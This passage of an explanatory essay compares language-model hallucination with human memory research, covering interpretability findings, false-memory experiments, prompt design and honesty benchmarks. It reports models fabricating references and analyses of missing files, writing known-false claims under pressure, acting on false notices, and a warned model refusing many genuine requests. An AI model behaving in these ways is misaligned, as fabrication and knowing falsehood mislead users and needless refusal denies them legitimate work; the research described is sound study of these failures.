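The gate can also open by mistake. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" components, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. The gate had responded to the familiar name, although answering required knowing a title. This is only one case, but it suggests how a model can invent references on subjects that its training text covered at length.

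Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is partial. Their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to change activations by large amounts to get interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" components did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although their account predicts that it would.

Later work shows that not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that its training text had probably covered. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and never declined one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. This model seems to decline when it sees a recent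 date rather than when a fact is unfamiliar.

Kazei also changed the model's activations just before the reply began. A push in one direction made most wrong answers start like refusals, but only about a third of them ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how a reply opens but has little to do with whether the model can produce the fact. Kazei found no component specific to confabulation. Wrong answers seemed to come from the ordinary answering process with a fact missing, which supports the philosophers who argue that true and false sentences come from the same process. These results come from a very small model, and larger ones may well differ.

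The gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the failed check in theories of clinical confabulation, but it acts before there is an answer to check, whereas Moscovitch's patients fail to compare a memory they have already retrieved with other things they know. Ferrando and colleagues found a component in an earlier Gemma chat model that is more active before wrong answers than before right ones, but it separates the two only moderately, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

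### From one false statement to the next

Once a model has written a false statement, that statement is part of the context for everything that follows. After Llama 2 produced the title of a non-existent paper on detritivores, the most probable continuation was a summary of a paper with that title, because writers rarely give a reference and then add that it doesn't exist. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say of the Karpathy answer that a plausible guess is the expected result once the model has begun to give a title. Researchers call this accumulation of errors "snowballing", and Kalai and colleagues list it among the known causes of hallucination, citing a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues.

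HW similarly reconciled a false statement with true ones by saying that he had adopted his children. But he was defending a belief, whereas a model only has to produce text in which the second statement fits the first.

The opening of a reply doesn't fully determine the rest. When Kazei forced Qwen's replies to start with the words of a refusal, without changing any activations, about two thirds still went on to answer. A model's dependence on earlier text can also prevent errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and then counted one.

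### Word lists in the context

Researchers have given models the word lists that make people falsely remember a theme word that was not on the list. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) put twelve lists into the opening message of a chat and then asked about 168 words, one at a time, using 30 versions of the prompt. People given these lists wrongly accept about 70 percent of the theme words.

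| Model | Accepted missing theme words | Accepted other unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Two of the small models showed a weak form of the human illusion. Qwen2 7B accepted about a third of all unseen words, whether or not they fitted the theme of a list, so the theme does not explain its errors. The three large models made almost no errors.

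De Langis and colleagues suggest that models encode information more reliably than human short-term memory does, but they did not test this. More simply, the lists were in the context throughout, as if a participant still had the list on the desk, and the larger models were better at using it. All six models in the study could also repeat 50 digits in order almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. None of the models had learned the lists in training, so the experiment does not show whether a list stored in the weights would produce the illusion.

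Size is not the whole explanation. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave eight such lists to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which accepted 11.4 percent of theme words and 5.3 percent of other unseen words. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, rejected every theme word. Cao and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe GPT-4.1's result as highly consistent with the human effect, since people accept most of the missing theme words, and eight lists provide only eight theme words to test. Prompt wording also matters, as de Langis and colleagues found that a different version could reverse which of two models did better.

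Another of Cao and colleagues' experiments produced many more errors. They gave 980 statements to GPT-4.1, each pairing an invented object name with an invented place name. Some names appeared in one pair and others in up to 20. They then asked about all the real pairs and about as many false ones, made by recombining the same names. The model recognised between 97 and 99 percent of the real pairs, however often the names recurred. But it accepted 17 percent of the false pairs when each name had appeared once, and 53 percent when each had appeared 20 times. False acceptances also rose as the test went on and the context grew longer, from 13 percent at the start to 65 percent at the end, while recognition of real pairs improved slightly.

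GPT-4.1 had therefore not lost the real pairs. Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence of familiarity accumulates, so a false pair made of two familiar names also seems familiar. This fits how attention works, because attention compares the current tokens with everything earlier in the context and returns a mixture weighted by similarity. People also accept more false pairs when the same items appear in several pairs. In one 1983 experiment, the rate rose from 9 to 22 percent as the number of pairs per item went from one to four. In another experiment, however, people also recognised fewer of the real pairs, whereas GPT-4.1 did not.

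### Retelling the news

Bartlett's readers changed a story to fit their expectations, and models do something similar to news. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, collected 2,000 English articles and had three small commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) rewrite each one. The models wrote summaries about half as long as the originals, and stories of about 200 words told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a neighbour or a historian. The story prompt included an instruction not to invent facts.

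The two models that had not written a given text then compared it with the article and looked for six kinds of distortion. They also judged whether the narrator's viewpoint justified each change, and the table leaves out those they considered justified.

| Distortion | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Adds facts or evaluations that are not in the article | 41.7% | 54.6% |
| States a contested claim as fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
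| Omits important content | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Weakens a stated cause to a mere sequence | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Removes the person or group who did the harm | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Swaps perpetrator and victim | 0% | 1.2% |

The judges differed so much in strictness that the individual percentages are unreliable. For additions in summaries, the standard deviation between judges was 32 points. The difference between summaries and stories is more reliable, because it held for every judge. In 6.4 percent of stories and 0.4 percent of summaries, both judges agreed that there was a distortion of who did what to whom or of what caused what.

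One article reported that police had arrested a man for allegedly raping his former partner. The story based on it said that a conversation between the two "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which makes the conversation the agent instead of the man. No sentence in the story contradicts the article. Of 1,445 stories about harmful events, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source, and at least one judge found a distortion of responsibility in a third of these. Both judges agreed on only 27 of them, so there are few clear cases. About two thirds of the distortions concerning perpetrators reduced their responsibility, counting only those whose direction could be determined.

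Park and colleagues also conclude that the models replaced details about time with different ones, because 66 percent of the time expressions in the stories did not match any in the article. This conclusion is less convincing because the prompt required every story to open with the year and month in a fixed format. The stories averaged fewer than two time expressions each, so that opening may account for much of the apparent replacement.

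The changes resemble those Bartlett found, but they can't have the same cause. His readers wrote from memory, and Bergman and Roediger found that distortion grew with delay. The models had the article in their context while they wrote, so forgetting can't explain what they changed. The kind of text they were asked for made a difference. A story told by a neighbour has a conventional shape, and the models fitted the events to it. A human writer who could consult the article would be a fairer comparison than a participant in a memory experiment, but Park and colleagues did not include one.

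### Weights and context

The comparison with memory works best for the knowledge a model stores in its weights. Training compresses a huge amount of text, so patterns and often-repeated facts survive better than details mentioned once, much as repeated study helped McDermott's participants. The formula for the remembered bus ride also describes what happens when a detail is missing. As the memory trace gets noisier, its influence on the estimate falls toward zero, and the estimate becomes whatever is usual. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday likewise produces a typical date.

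But the argument for filling gaps does not apply to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A passenger who combines a poor memory of how long a journey took with the usual journey time will often be only a few minutes out, which is still useful, but a birthday that is wrong by a day is as wrong as any other incorrect date. Guessing a plausible answer for an arbitrary fact therefore adds almost nothing to accuracy and makes it harder to tell that the answer is a guess.

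Most of the comparison with human memory fails for text in a model's context window. The exact words remain available, so gist does not outlast detail as it does in people, and larger models almost never mistake a list's missing theme word for one they were shown. Meaning also matters less. When Cao and colleagues replaced people and places with nonsense strings, GPT-4.1's accuracy in recognising pairs fell only from 99.4 to 96.8 percent. The remaining errors come from combining parts of different statements or from adapting the source to the kind of text requested. A model that misreports a document can be given the relevant passage again, whereas Moscovitch could not restore the 30 years of memories HW had lost.

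## Asking questions that do not force or suggest an answer

A question can press a respondent for a detail they don't have, or supply the detail itself. Either can permanently distort a witness's account, so psychologists have developed interview methods that avoid both. Much of their advice also works for questioning a language model, although models invent missing details or accept suggested ones for partly different reasons than people do.

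### What questions do to witnesses

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, using a different verb for some students. The estimates averaged 40.8 miles an hour for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The verb might only have swayed people who were hesitating between two numbers, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students and one film. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third group.

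Even the choice between "the" and "a" can affect the answer. In 1975 Loftus and Guido Zanni showed people a film, then asked some of them "Did you see the broken headlight?" and others "Did you see a broken headlight?" The first question implies that there was a broken headlight. It led more people to report things that were not in the film, and fewer to say "I don't know".

In the *misinformation effect*, people encounter false information after an event, often inside a question, and later report it as part of the event. Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. Suppose a man in a series of slides picks up a hammer, and a text later calls it a screwdriver. Given a choice between the two, many people pick the screwdriver. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza offered a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. Misled people then chose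 the hammer about as often as people who had not read the false text, so the text had not erased their memory of the hammer. Some of the people who pick the screwdriver probably never noticed the tool in the slides and rely on the text, while others probably remember both tools and trust the text.

People can also supply the false detail themselves. In 1998 Jennifer Ackil and Zaragoza showed a film clip to schoolchildren and college students, then asked about events that were not in it. Some participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, a method known as *forced report*. They clearly would not have answered the questions about these events if they could have declined. A week later, participants of every age remembered some of their own inventions as things they had seen, and children did so more than adults. In 2001 Zaragoza and colleagues found that this *forced fabrication*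 effect is stronger when the interviewer confirms the invented answer.

A chatbot can give the same kind of confirmation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and most then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. A chatbot that praised and elaborated on people's answers produced false memories on 36.4 percent of the misleading items, compared with 21.6 percent for a written questionnaire and 10.8 percent for people who had no misleading questions. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree, so the result does not show what an ordinary chatbot would do.

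The simplest protection is to let people decline to answer. Alan Scoboria and Stephanie Fisico (2013) found that interviews improved when the interviewer encouraged "don't know" answers and then asked what each one meant. A witness who says "I don't know" when asked about a robber's hat may mean that the robber wore none, or that they can't remember. In the first case, an interviewer who doesn't follow up loses information about the robbery.

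In the *cognitive interview*, which Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed for the police in the 1980s, the interviewer asks the witness to think back to their surroundings and state of mind at the time, to report everything that comes to mind, and to go through the events in a different order or from another person's position. In later versions, the interviewer also starts with open questions, avoids interrupting and discourages guessing. In 2010 Amina Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser pooled 25 years of experiments and found that, compared with other interviews, the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 1.20 standard deviations and the number of errors by 0.24. Witnesses make a few more mistakes because they say much more, but the share of details that are correct hardly changes. In a 1999 meta-analysis, that share was about 85 percent in cognitive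 interviews and 82 percent in standard ones.

### A procedure for models

The memory exercises in the cognitive interview are of little use for questioning a model about a document. Thinking back to a scene gives a person more cues to an episode they lived through, but a model already has the text in its context. "Report everything" may even do harm, since a model can always produce more text. The rules about how to ask are more useful:

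1. Start with an open question about what the source contains.
2. Say explicitly that "I don't know" or "it isn't there" is an acceptable answer.
3. Don't take for granted anything that the source might not support.
4. Leave out details that you want the model to find.
5. Word follow-up questions so that they don't reveal which answer you hope for.

Suppose someone wants to know what happened to a proposal for a new office in Leeds, and writes this prompt:

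> Summarise the three reasons the board gave in the attached minutes for rejecting the Leeds site, including the flood risk, with a page number for each.

The prompt assumes that the file arrived, that the board rejected the site and that it gave exactly three reasons. It supplies one of the reasons and leaves no room to report that the board only postponed the decision. If it did postpone it, a model can follow these instructions only by inventing something, like the participants in Ackil and Zaragoza's experiment. A better prompt would be:

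> I have tried to attach the minutes of the March board meeting. If you can't read them, say so and stop. What, if anything, do they record about the Leeds site? Quote the passage that supports each point. "The minutes don't contain anything about it" is a complete answer.

If the model replies that the minutes record a rejection, the user can ask for the reasons. A neutral follow-up is "Which passage supports that?" "Wasn't it because of the flooding?" suggests an answer. "Are you sure?" sounds neutral, but it signals displeasure if the user asks it only after unwelcome answers.

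A user who needs to know about flooding can ask whether the minutes mention it, then ask the same question about something they certainly don't mention, such as asbestos. If the model answers "yes" to both, its answer about flooding is weak evidence. Scoboria and Fisico's second step also applies when a model answers that it can't tell. The user should find out whether the file is unreadable, the minutes don't mention the subject or the wording is ambiguous, because each problem has a different remedy.

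A badly questioned witness may remember the suggestion for good, leaving a second interviewer unable to start again with the original memory. A model that has invented a reason may also build on it in later answers, but the user can ask again in a new conversation, which keeps nothing from the first unless the product carries notes between conversations. It is therefore better to start again than to argue with a model that has begun to fabricate.

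### Tests with the evidence removed

Developers run tests like the asbestos question on a large scale. They remove something the model needs to answer a question, ask the question anyway, and count how often the model answers as if nothing were missing.

In 2025, OpenAI asked its models questions about charts after removing the images. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7 percent of the time, and its successor GPT-5 did so 9 percent of the time. Hetzscholdt (2026) recounts the result in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay he credits to Anthropic's model Claude. The essay also lists ordinary ways for a document to go missing: an upload fails, a scanned PDF has no text layer, the software cuts off a long file, or a link leads to a login page. Often the model gets no error message, only a request to summarise something.

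Anthropic's 2026 tests cover more cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card, a report on abilities and risks, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April. It describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that requires tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. Earlier Claude models often made up both a command and its result. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided this on only 26.0 percent of the missing-tool prompts. Mythos Preview avoided it on 84.8 percent, usually by stating that it lacked the tool and offering an alternative, and it passed 93.8 percent of the missing-material prompts. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives Opus 4.7's scores on the two sets as 89.5 and 91.8 percent.

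A model that always claimed it could not see the attachment would have a pass rate of 100 percent, so a tester should also run the same prompts with the attachment included and count how often the model wrongly reports it missing.

In a *false-premise test*, the question itself contains an error. For example, "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" assumes that he failed, which he did not. A wrong answer may mean that the model has learned the myth as fact, or that it can identify the premise as false but answers as if it were true. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* describes a version that Anthropic used in late 2025 to separate these two cases. Testers first ask the model directly whether the premise is true, and then see whether it accepts the premise in another question.

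Mythos Preview scored 80.0 percent on a harder version of this test, Opus 4.6 scored 76.0 and Opus 4.7 scored 77.2. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the caption on Anthropic's chart reads "Dishonesty rate", which would reverse the ranking. The caption is almost certainly a mistake, because the chart's title and context concern honesty, and the account of Opus 4.7 describes its score as the rate at which the model pushes back. If so, these models still accepted about a fifth to a quarter of the false premises. Progress on false premises was much slower than on missing tools, perhaps because a model can check its context for a tool but needs relevant knowledge to recognise a false premise.

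Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section for either kind of test. Instead, other Claude models tested the new model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge model scored it for misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented these significantly less than its predecessors did. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a user will encounter the problem.

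### Misleading statements and repeated pressure

A user may also supply a document that contains false information. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, selected multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They added a paragraph supporting a particular wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. In one condition the paragraph came in a separate message from the user, and in another it appeared as an earlier message from the model itself.

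Five of the six chat models switched more often when the paragraph came from the user. To see whether training had caused this, Han and colleagues tested the base versions of the four open models. All four base models gave most weight to the assistant's message, but after training to follow instructions, three of them gave most weight to the user's. This training makes an assistant useful, but it also seems to make a user's mistakes more influential.

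The false paragraph can't have damaged the model's knowledge in this experiment, because the weights don't change. McCloskey and Zaragoza had to devise a special test to show that the hammer was still in memory, but here the right answer returns when the paragraph is deleted. However, the prompt required the models to select an option, so they could not report that the document conflicted with their knowledge. The models might have switched answers less often in a free-report version.

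Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, studied what models do with information they rate as untrustworthy. They wrote 196 false notices that asked for a payment, a password or a change of schedule. Five models first rated each notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so. Even when the models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action in 27 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model.

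Some of these actions are easier to excuse than others. A model cannot check whether a meeting has really moved to another room, and the user has asked it to update the calendar. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash refused every request for payments or passwords but carried out 48 percent of the false schedule changes. Kanaan and colleagues also did not separate models that acted silently from those that added a warning.

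When the user forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, instead of asking for the specific action, harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their earlier level. For notices that the models distrusted, the rate of harmful actions fell from 67 to 27 percent. However, the models also completed fewer legitimate requests, by a similar proportion. Without the credibility question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A user can therefore benefit from asking for an assessment of a document before asking for any action based on it.

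Other experiments repeat the pressure over several turns. University of Arizona News' *Study*, a press release from 2026, describes tests of seven models, all now old, in conversations that repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed the false statements most readily and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least. Every model was more susceptible on obscure topics, as one would expect if well-learned facts are harder to override than weakly learned ones. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation, so a user who stopped one turn earlier could have left with the opposite answer.

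Four of the seven corrected all their errors when they got a second chance. Asking a model twice may therefore help, but the second question also suggests that the first answer was wrong. The value of asking again depends on how often it makes a model abandon a correct answer.

Newer models are not always better at resisting pressure to make false claims. On the MASK benchmark, which tests honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 scored lower than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that the model more readily wrote false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) steered it that way. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but treated the request as low-harm. The same model misreported its inputs less than its predecessors did, so success on missing-input tests does not guarantee resistance to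 pressure.

### Do warnings help?

Han and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt telling the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On one set of questions, this cut the rate of switching by 69.1 percent for GPT-4o and 20.1 percent for GPT-4o mini. The paper also describes these figures as percentage points, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The rate barely changed for the four open models, which are all much smaller than today's leading systems.

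Kanaan and colleagues compared a short warning about false information with an unrelated message of the same length. They also checked how the warning affected genuine requests.

| Model | Harmful actions, unrelated message | Harmful actions, warning | Genuine requests completed, no message | Genuine requests completed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
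| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The warning reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3, where the change was too small to rule out chance. Longer messages with worked examples of deception did no better. But the warning also made Gemini stop completing nearly half of the genuine requests it had handled before. For someone who processes invoices all day, that may be worse than occasionally processing a false one. Gemma 2 27B gained almost as much protection as Gemini while failing to complete far fewer genuine requests, so a warning needs testing on the model that will receive it.

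Permission to say "I don't know" can prevent an invented answer, but it can also lead a model to decline a question it would have answered correctly. To measure both effects, testers can ask some questions whose answers are known to be in the source and some whose answers are known to be absent, with and without the permission, and count the invented answers and the unnecessary refusals. The right balance between the two depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes each.

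A prompt also can't give a model a fact it lacks or the ability to recognise its own ignorance, as DeepSeek-V3 showed when it invented birthdays for Adam Kalai. Even a prompt that improves a model's judgement may not change the model's behaviour. In Kanaan and colleagues' experiment, the warning improved the credibility ratings that all five models gave, but Qwen3 still acted on the false notices almost every time.

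Training changes a model's weights, but its effect can still depend on how the prompt is worded. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse false notices, then tested it on real scams and on false claims from fact-checkers' archives. Training reduced harmful actions from 78 to 27 percent when the model first rated each message. Without the rating question, it reduced them only from 92 to 71 percent, and that result varied widely between training runs.

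## Telling missing knowledge from knowledge that was not retrieved

A wrong answer to a neutral question can mean that the respondent never stored the fact, or that the fact is stored but the question did not elicit it. Asking again can help only in the second case. In the 1960s, psychologists worked out how to tell the two cases apart, and researchers have since adapted the approach to language models.

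### Availability and accessibility

In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. Each group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half of the students then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half did so on answer sheets printed with the category names. On the hardest list, with 48 words from 48 categories, students with the category names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the students without the category names must have stored many of the words they left out. Those words were *available* in memory but not *accessible* with the cues the students had.

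A category name also makes guessing easier, because someone who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked for this using published norms for which words people think of first. On one list, the category names led students to write 3.1 more words on average. Guessing would have made about 0.16 of those correct, but the students got 1.7 more words right.

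People can also recover a memory without any hint. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving had people recall the same list three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled all three times.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew a similar distinction for models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. They count it as *known* if the model correctly answers four questions about it, two of which reverse the order in which the article gives the information. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, the Boardwalk club, for example, but not which band played its first gig there.

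The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. When models did reason first, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Models had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

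Part of the difference between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model may also infer a name it never stored from a passage of about a hundred words. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, they did no worse on the backward questions than on the forward ones, which suggests that they had stored the facts. Wikipedia is a favoured source of training text, so these figures are weak evidence about facts such as Adam Kalai's birthday, which may really be missing.

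### The Moses question

People can also fail to use knowledge they could easily retrieve. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many answer "two", though they know that it was Noah. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked participants four questions like this one, after warning them that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants gave the expected wrong answer 52.3 percent of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge. They did not make the mistake when the name was Nixon instead of Moses. One explanation is that people check only whether the question roughly matches what they remember, and Moses is close enough to Noah.

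Politeness (noticing the mistake but ignoring it) and careless reading explain little of the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested both explanations in four experiments with 914 people. In one, the options included "This question can't be answered in this form", so participants didn't have to ignore the mistake to give an answer. They still chose the expected wrong answer 52 percent of the time on items where they could later name the right person or thing. In another, participants who could earn up to €12 averaged 8.1 errors on 20 questions containing a mistake, compared with 9.6 for those without a bonus.

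*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) reports a study of the same illusion in patients. Participants judged statements such as the claim that Moses brought the animals onto the ark. The false element varied from one closely related to the truth to one completely unrelated. Patients with and without confabulation both had more trouble than healthy people rejecting related substitutes, but only the confabulating patients also accepted unrelated ones unusually often. Judging a ready-made statement requires little searching of memory, so the result points to a weak check after retrieval, as Moscovitch's theory would predict.

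### The re-elicitation test

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, published in October 2026, Hazel Kim and colleagues turn repeated questioning into a formal test for models. The tester needs a question *Q* with a known answer and a set of test conditions, *V(Q)*. The conditions combine three kinds of change:

- paraphrases that keep the meaning and add no hints
- different instructions, such as a request for the answer only or permission to say "I don't know"
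- different decoding settings, which control how randomly the software draws each token

The tester grades every reply as correct, uncertain (the model declines or expresses doubt) or committed and wrong. If the reply to the original prompt is correct, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, where *c* stands for any condition, including the original prompt.

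| Label | Requirement | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable error | At least one reply is correct | ∃c: correct(c) |
| Expressed uncertainty | No reply is correct, and at least one is uncertain | ∀c: not correct(c), and ∃c: uncertain(c) |
| Persistent error | Every reply is committed and wrong | ∀c: not correct(c) and not uncertain(c) |

Kim and colleagues call recoverable errors "semantic illusions" and persistent errors "confabulations".

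The researchers used 30 paraphrases, four instructions and five decoding settings, for a total of 620 replies per question with the original wording included. Most testers need fewer, since the labels from about ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30 (0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Decoding mattered less. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply word for word only 34 percent of the time across conditions, but its labels agreed 85 percent of the time. The researchers therefore recommend ten paraphrases and decoding with little or no randomness. They also checked that the paraphrases did not, on the whole, raise the probability the model gave to the correct answer, as a hint would.

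Here is how the test might go for Calderon and colleagues' question about Oasis, with the instruction and decoding held fixed. The replies in this example and the next two are made up.

| | Wording | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? | The Smiths |
| 1 | What famous band had its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | The Smiths |
| 2 | The Boardwalk club hosted the first gig of which famous band? | Joy Division |
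| 3 | Which famous band made its live debut at the Boardwalk club? | The Smiths |
| 4 | At the Boardwalk club, which famous band gave its first concert? | The Stone Roses |
| 5 | Name the famous band whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club. | Oasis |
| 6 | Which well-known band gave its first performance at the Boardwalk club? | The Smiths |
| 7 | What well-known band's first show took place at the Boardwalk club? | The Smiths |
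| 8 | The first gig by which famous band was at the Boardwalk club? | Joy Division |
| 9 | Which famous band began its live career at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis |
| 10 | Tell me which famous band first played live at the Boardwalk club. | The Smiths |

Two replies are correct, so the error is recoverable. A version of the question that mentioned two brothers in the band would not count as a paraphrase, because it adds a clue.

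Suppose the tester asks how many students took part in Loftus and Palmer's first experiment on car accidents. The answer is 45. The model makes a persistent error if it replies "150", the size of their second experiment, to the original question and to all ten paraphrases.

Finally, the tester asks for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. The first reply is 3 July. The ten paraphrases produce 15 June, 1 January, 12 March, 3 July, 20 April, 8 May, 1 January, "I don't know", 17 August and 4 July. No date is right and one reply is "I don't know", so the label is expressed uncertainty. Without that reply, the label would have been persistent error, which applies when the model never gets the answer right, whether or not it repeats the same wrong answer.

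### Which errors existing methods can fix

Researchers have seldom made these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers about text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35 percent of the papers defined it as a confident error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so. Kim and colleagues looked more closely at 31 papers that dealt with factual errors and took uncertainty into account. Fourteen of these concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those fourteen had not checked whether rewording the question would fix the error.

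Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using trivia and other short factual questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When all the instructions asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the questions the models got wrong were recoverable errors, 36 percent were persistent and 2 percent were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that permitted "I don't know" cut persistent errors to 4 percent and raised expressed uncertainty to 32 percent. A single "I don't know" under any condition changes a question's label, so this increase does not show that the models would usually decline those questions.

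The methods corrected recoverable errors far more often than persistent ones. Methods that changed how the model computed its answer, or that reviewed the answer afterwards, corrected almost no persistent errors. Those that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of them but still did better on recoverable errors, perhaps because the added material often did not contain the missing fact.

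The table gives the average results of the seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty. In each cell, the first figure uses labels made without the "I don't know" instruction and the second uses labels made with it.

| | Persistent error | Recoverable error | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Wrong answers missed | 34% / 50% | 36% / 36% | 23% / 31% |
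| Flagged answers corrected | 4% / 2% | 30% / 30% | 0% / 0.4% |

These detectors give their highest scores to questions on which the model expresses doubt under some condition, because they measure uncertainty, which a committed wrong answer may not show. The model expresses no doubt under any condition about the errors that persist when it is allowed to decline, and the detectors miss half of those. The averages are rough, since miss rates varied between methods with a standard deviation of 21 to 34 points. Methods that read the model's activations detected persistent errors better than the others, so the activations may contain some trace of the problem even when the wording gives no sign of it.

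Kim and colleagues count a detector's high score for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because an admission of doubt is not a hallucination. That seems too harsh, since the label applies to the question, while the detector is given only the reply to the original prompt. In the birthday example, that reply was a confident "3 July", so flagging it would be correct.

### When every sample agrees

The re-elicitation test works only if the tester knows the correct answer. A user who doesn't know which band played at the Boardwalk gets four different names and can't tell that the third is a false lead and the fourth is right. An earlier approach avoids this requirement by measuring only how much the answers disagree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the 2024 paper with the sotorasib example, made this approach widely known.

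The software asks the same question several times with some randomness, then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "150" and "a hundred and fifty students" form one group. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers give KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and three give G12D, H is 0.88 bits. H would be 3.3 bits for ten different birthdays and 0 for ten identical answers. A high value suggests that the answer depends partly on chance.

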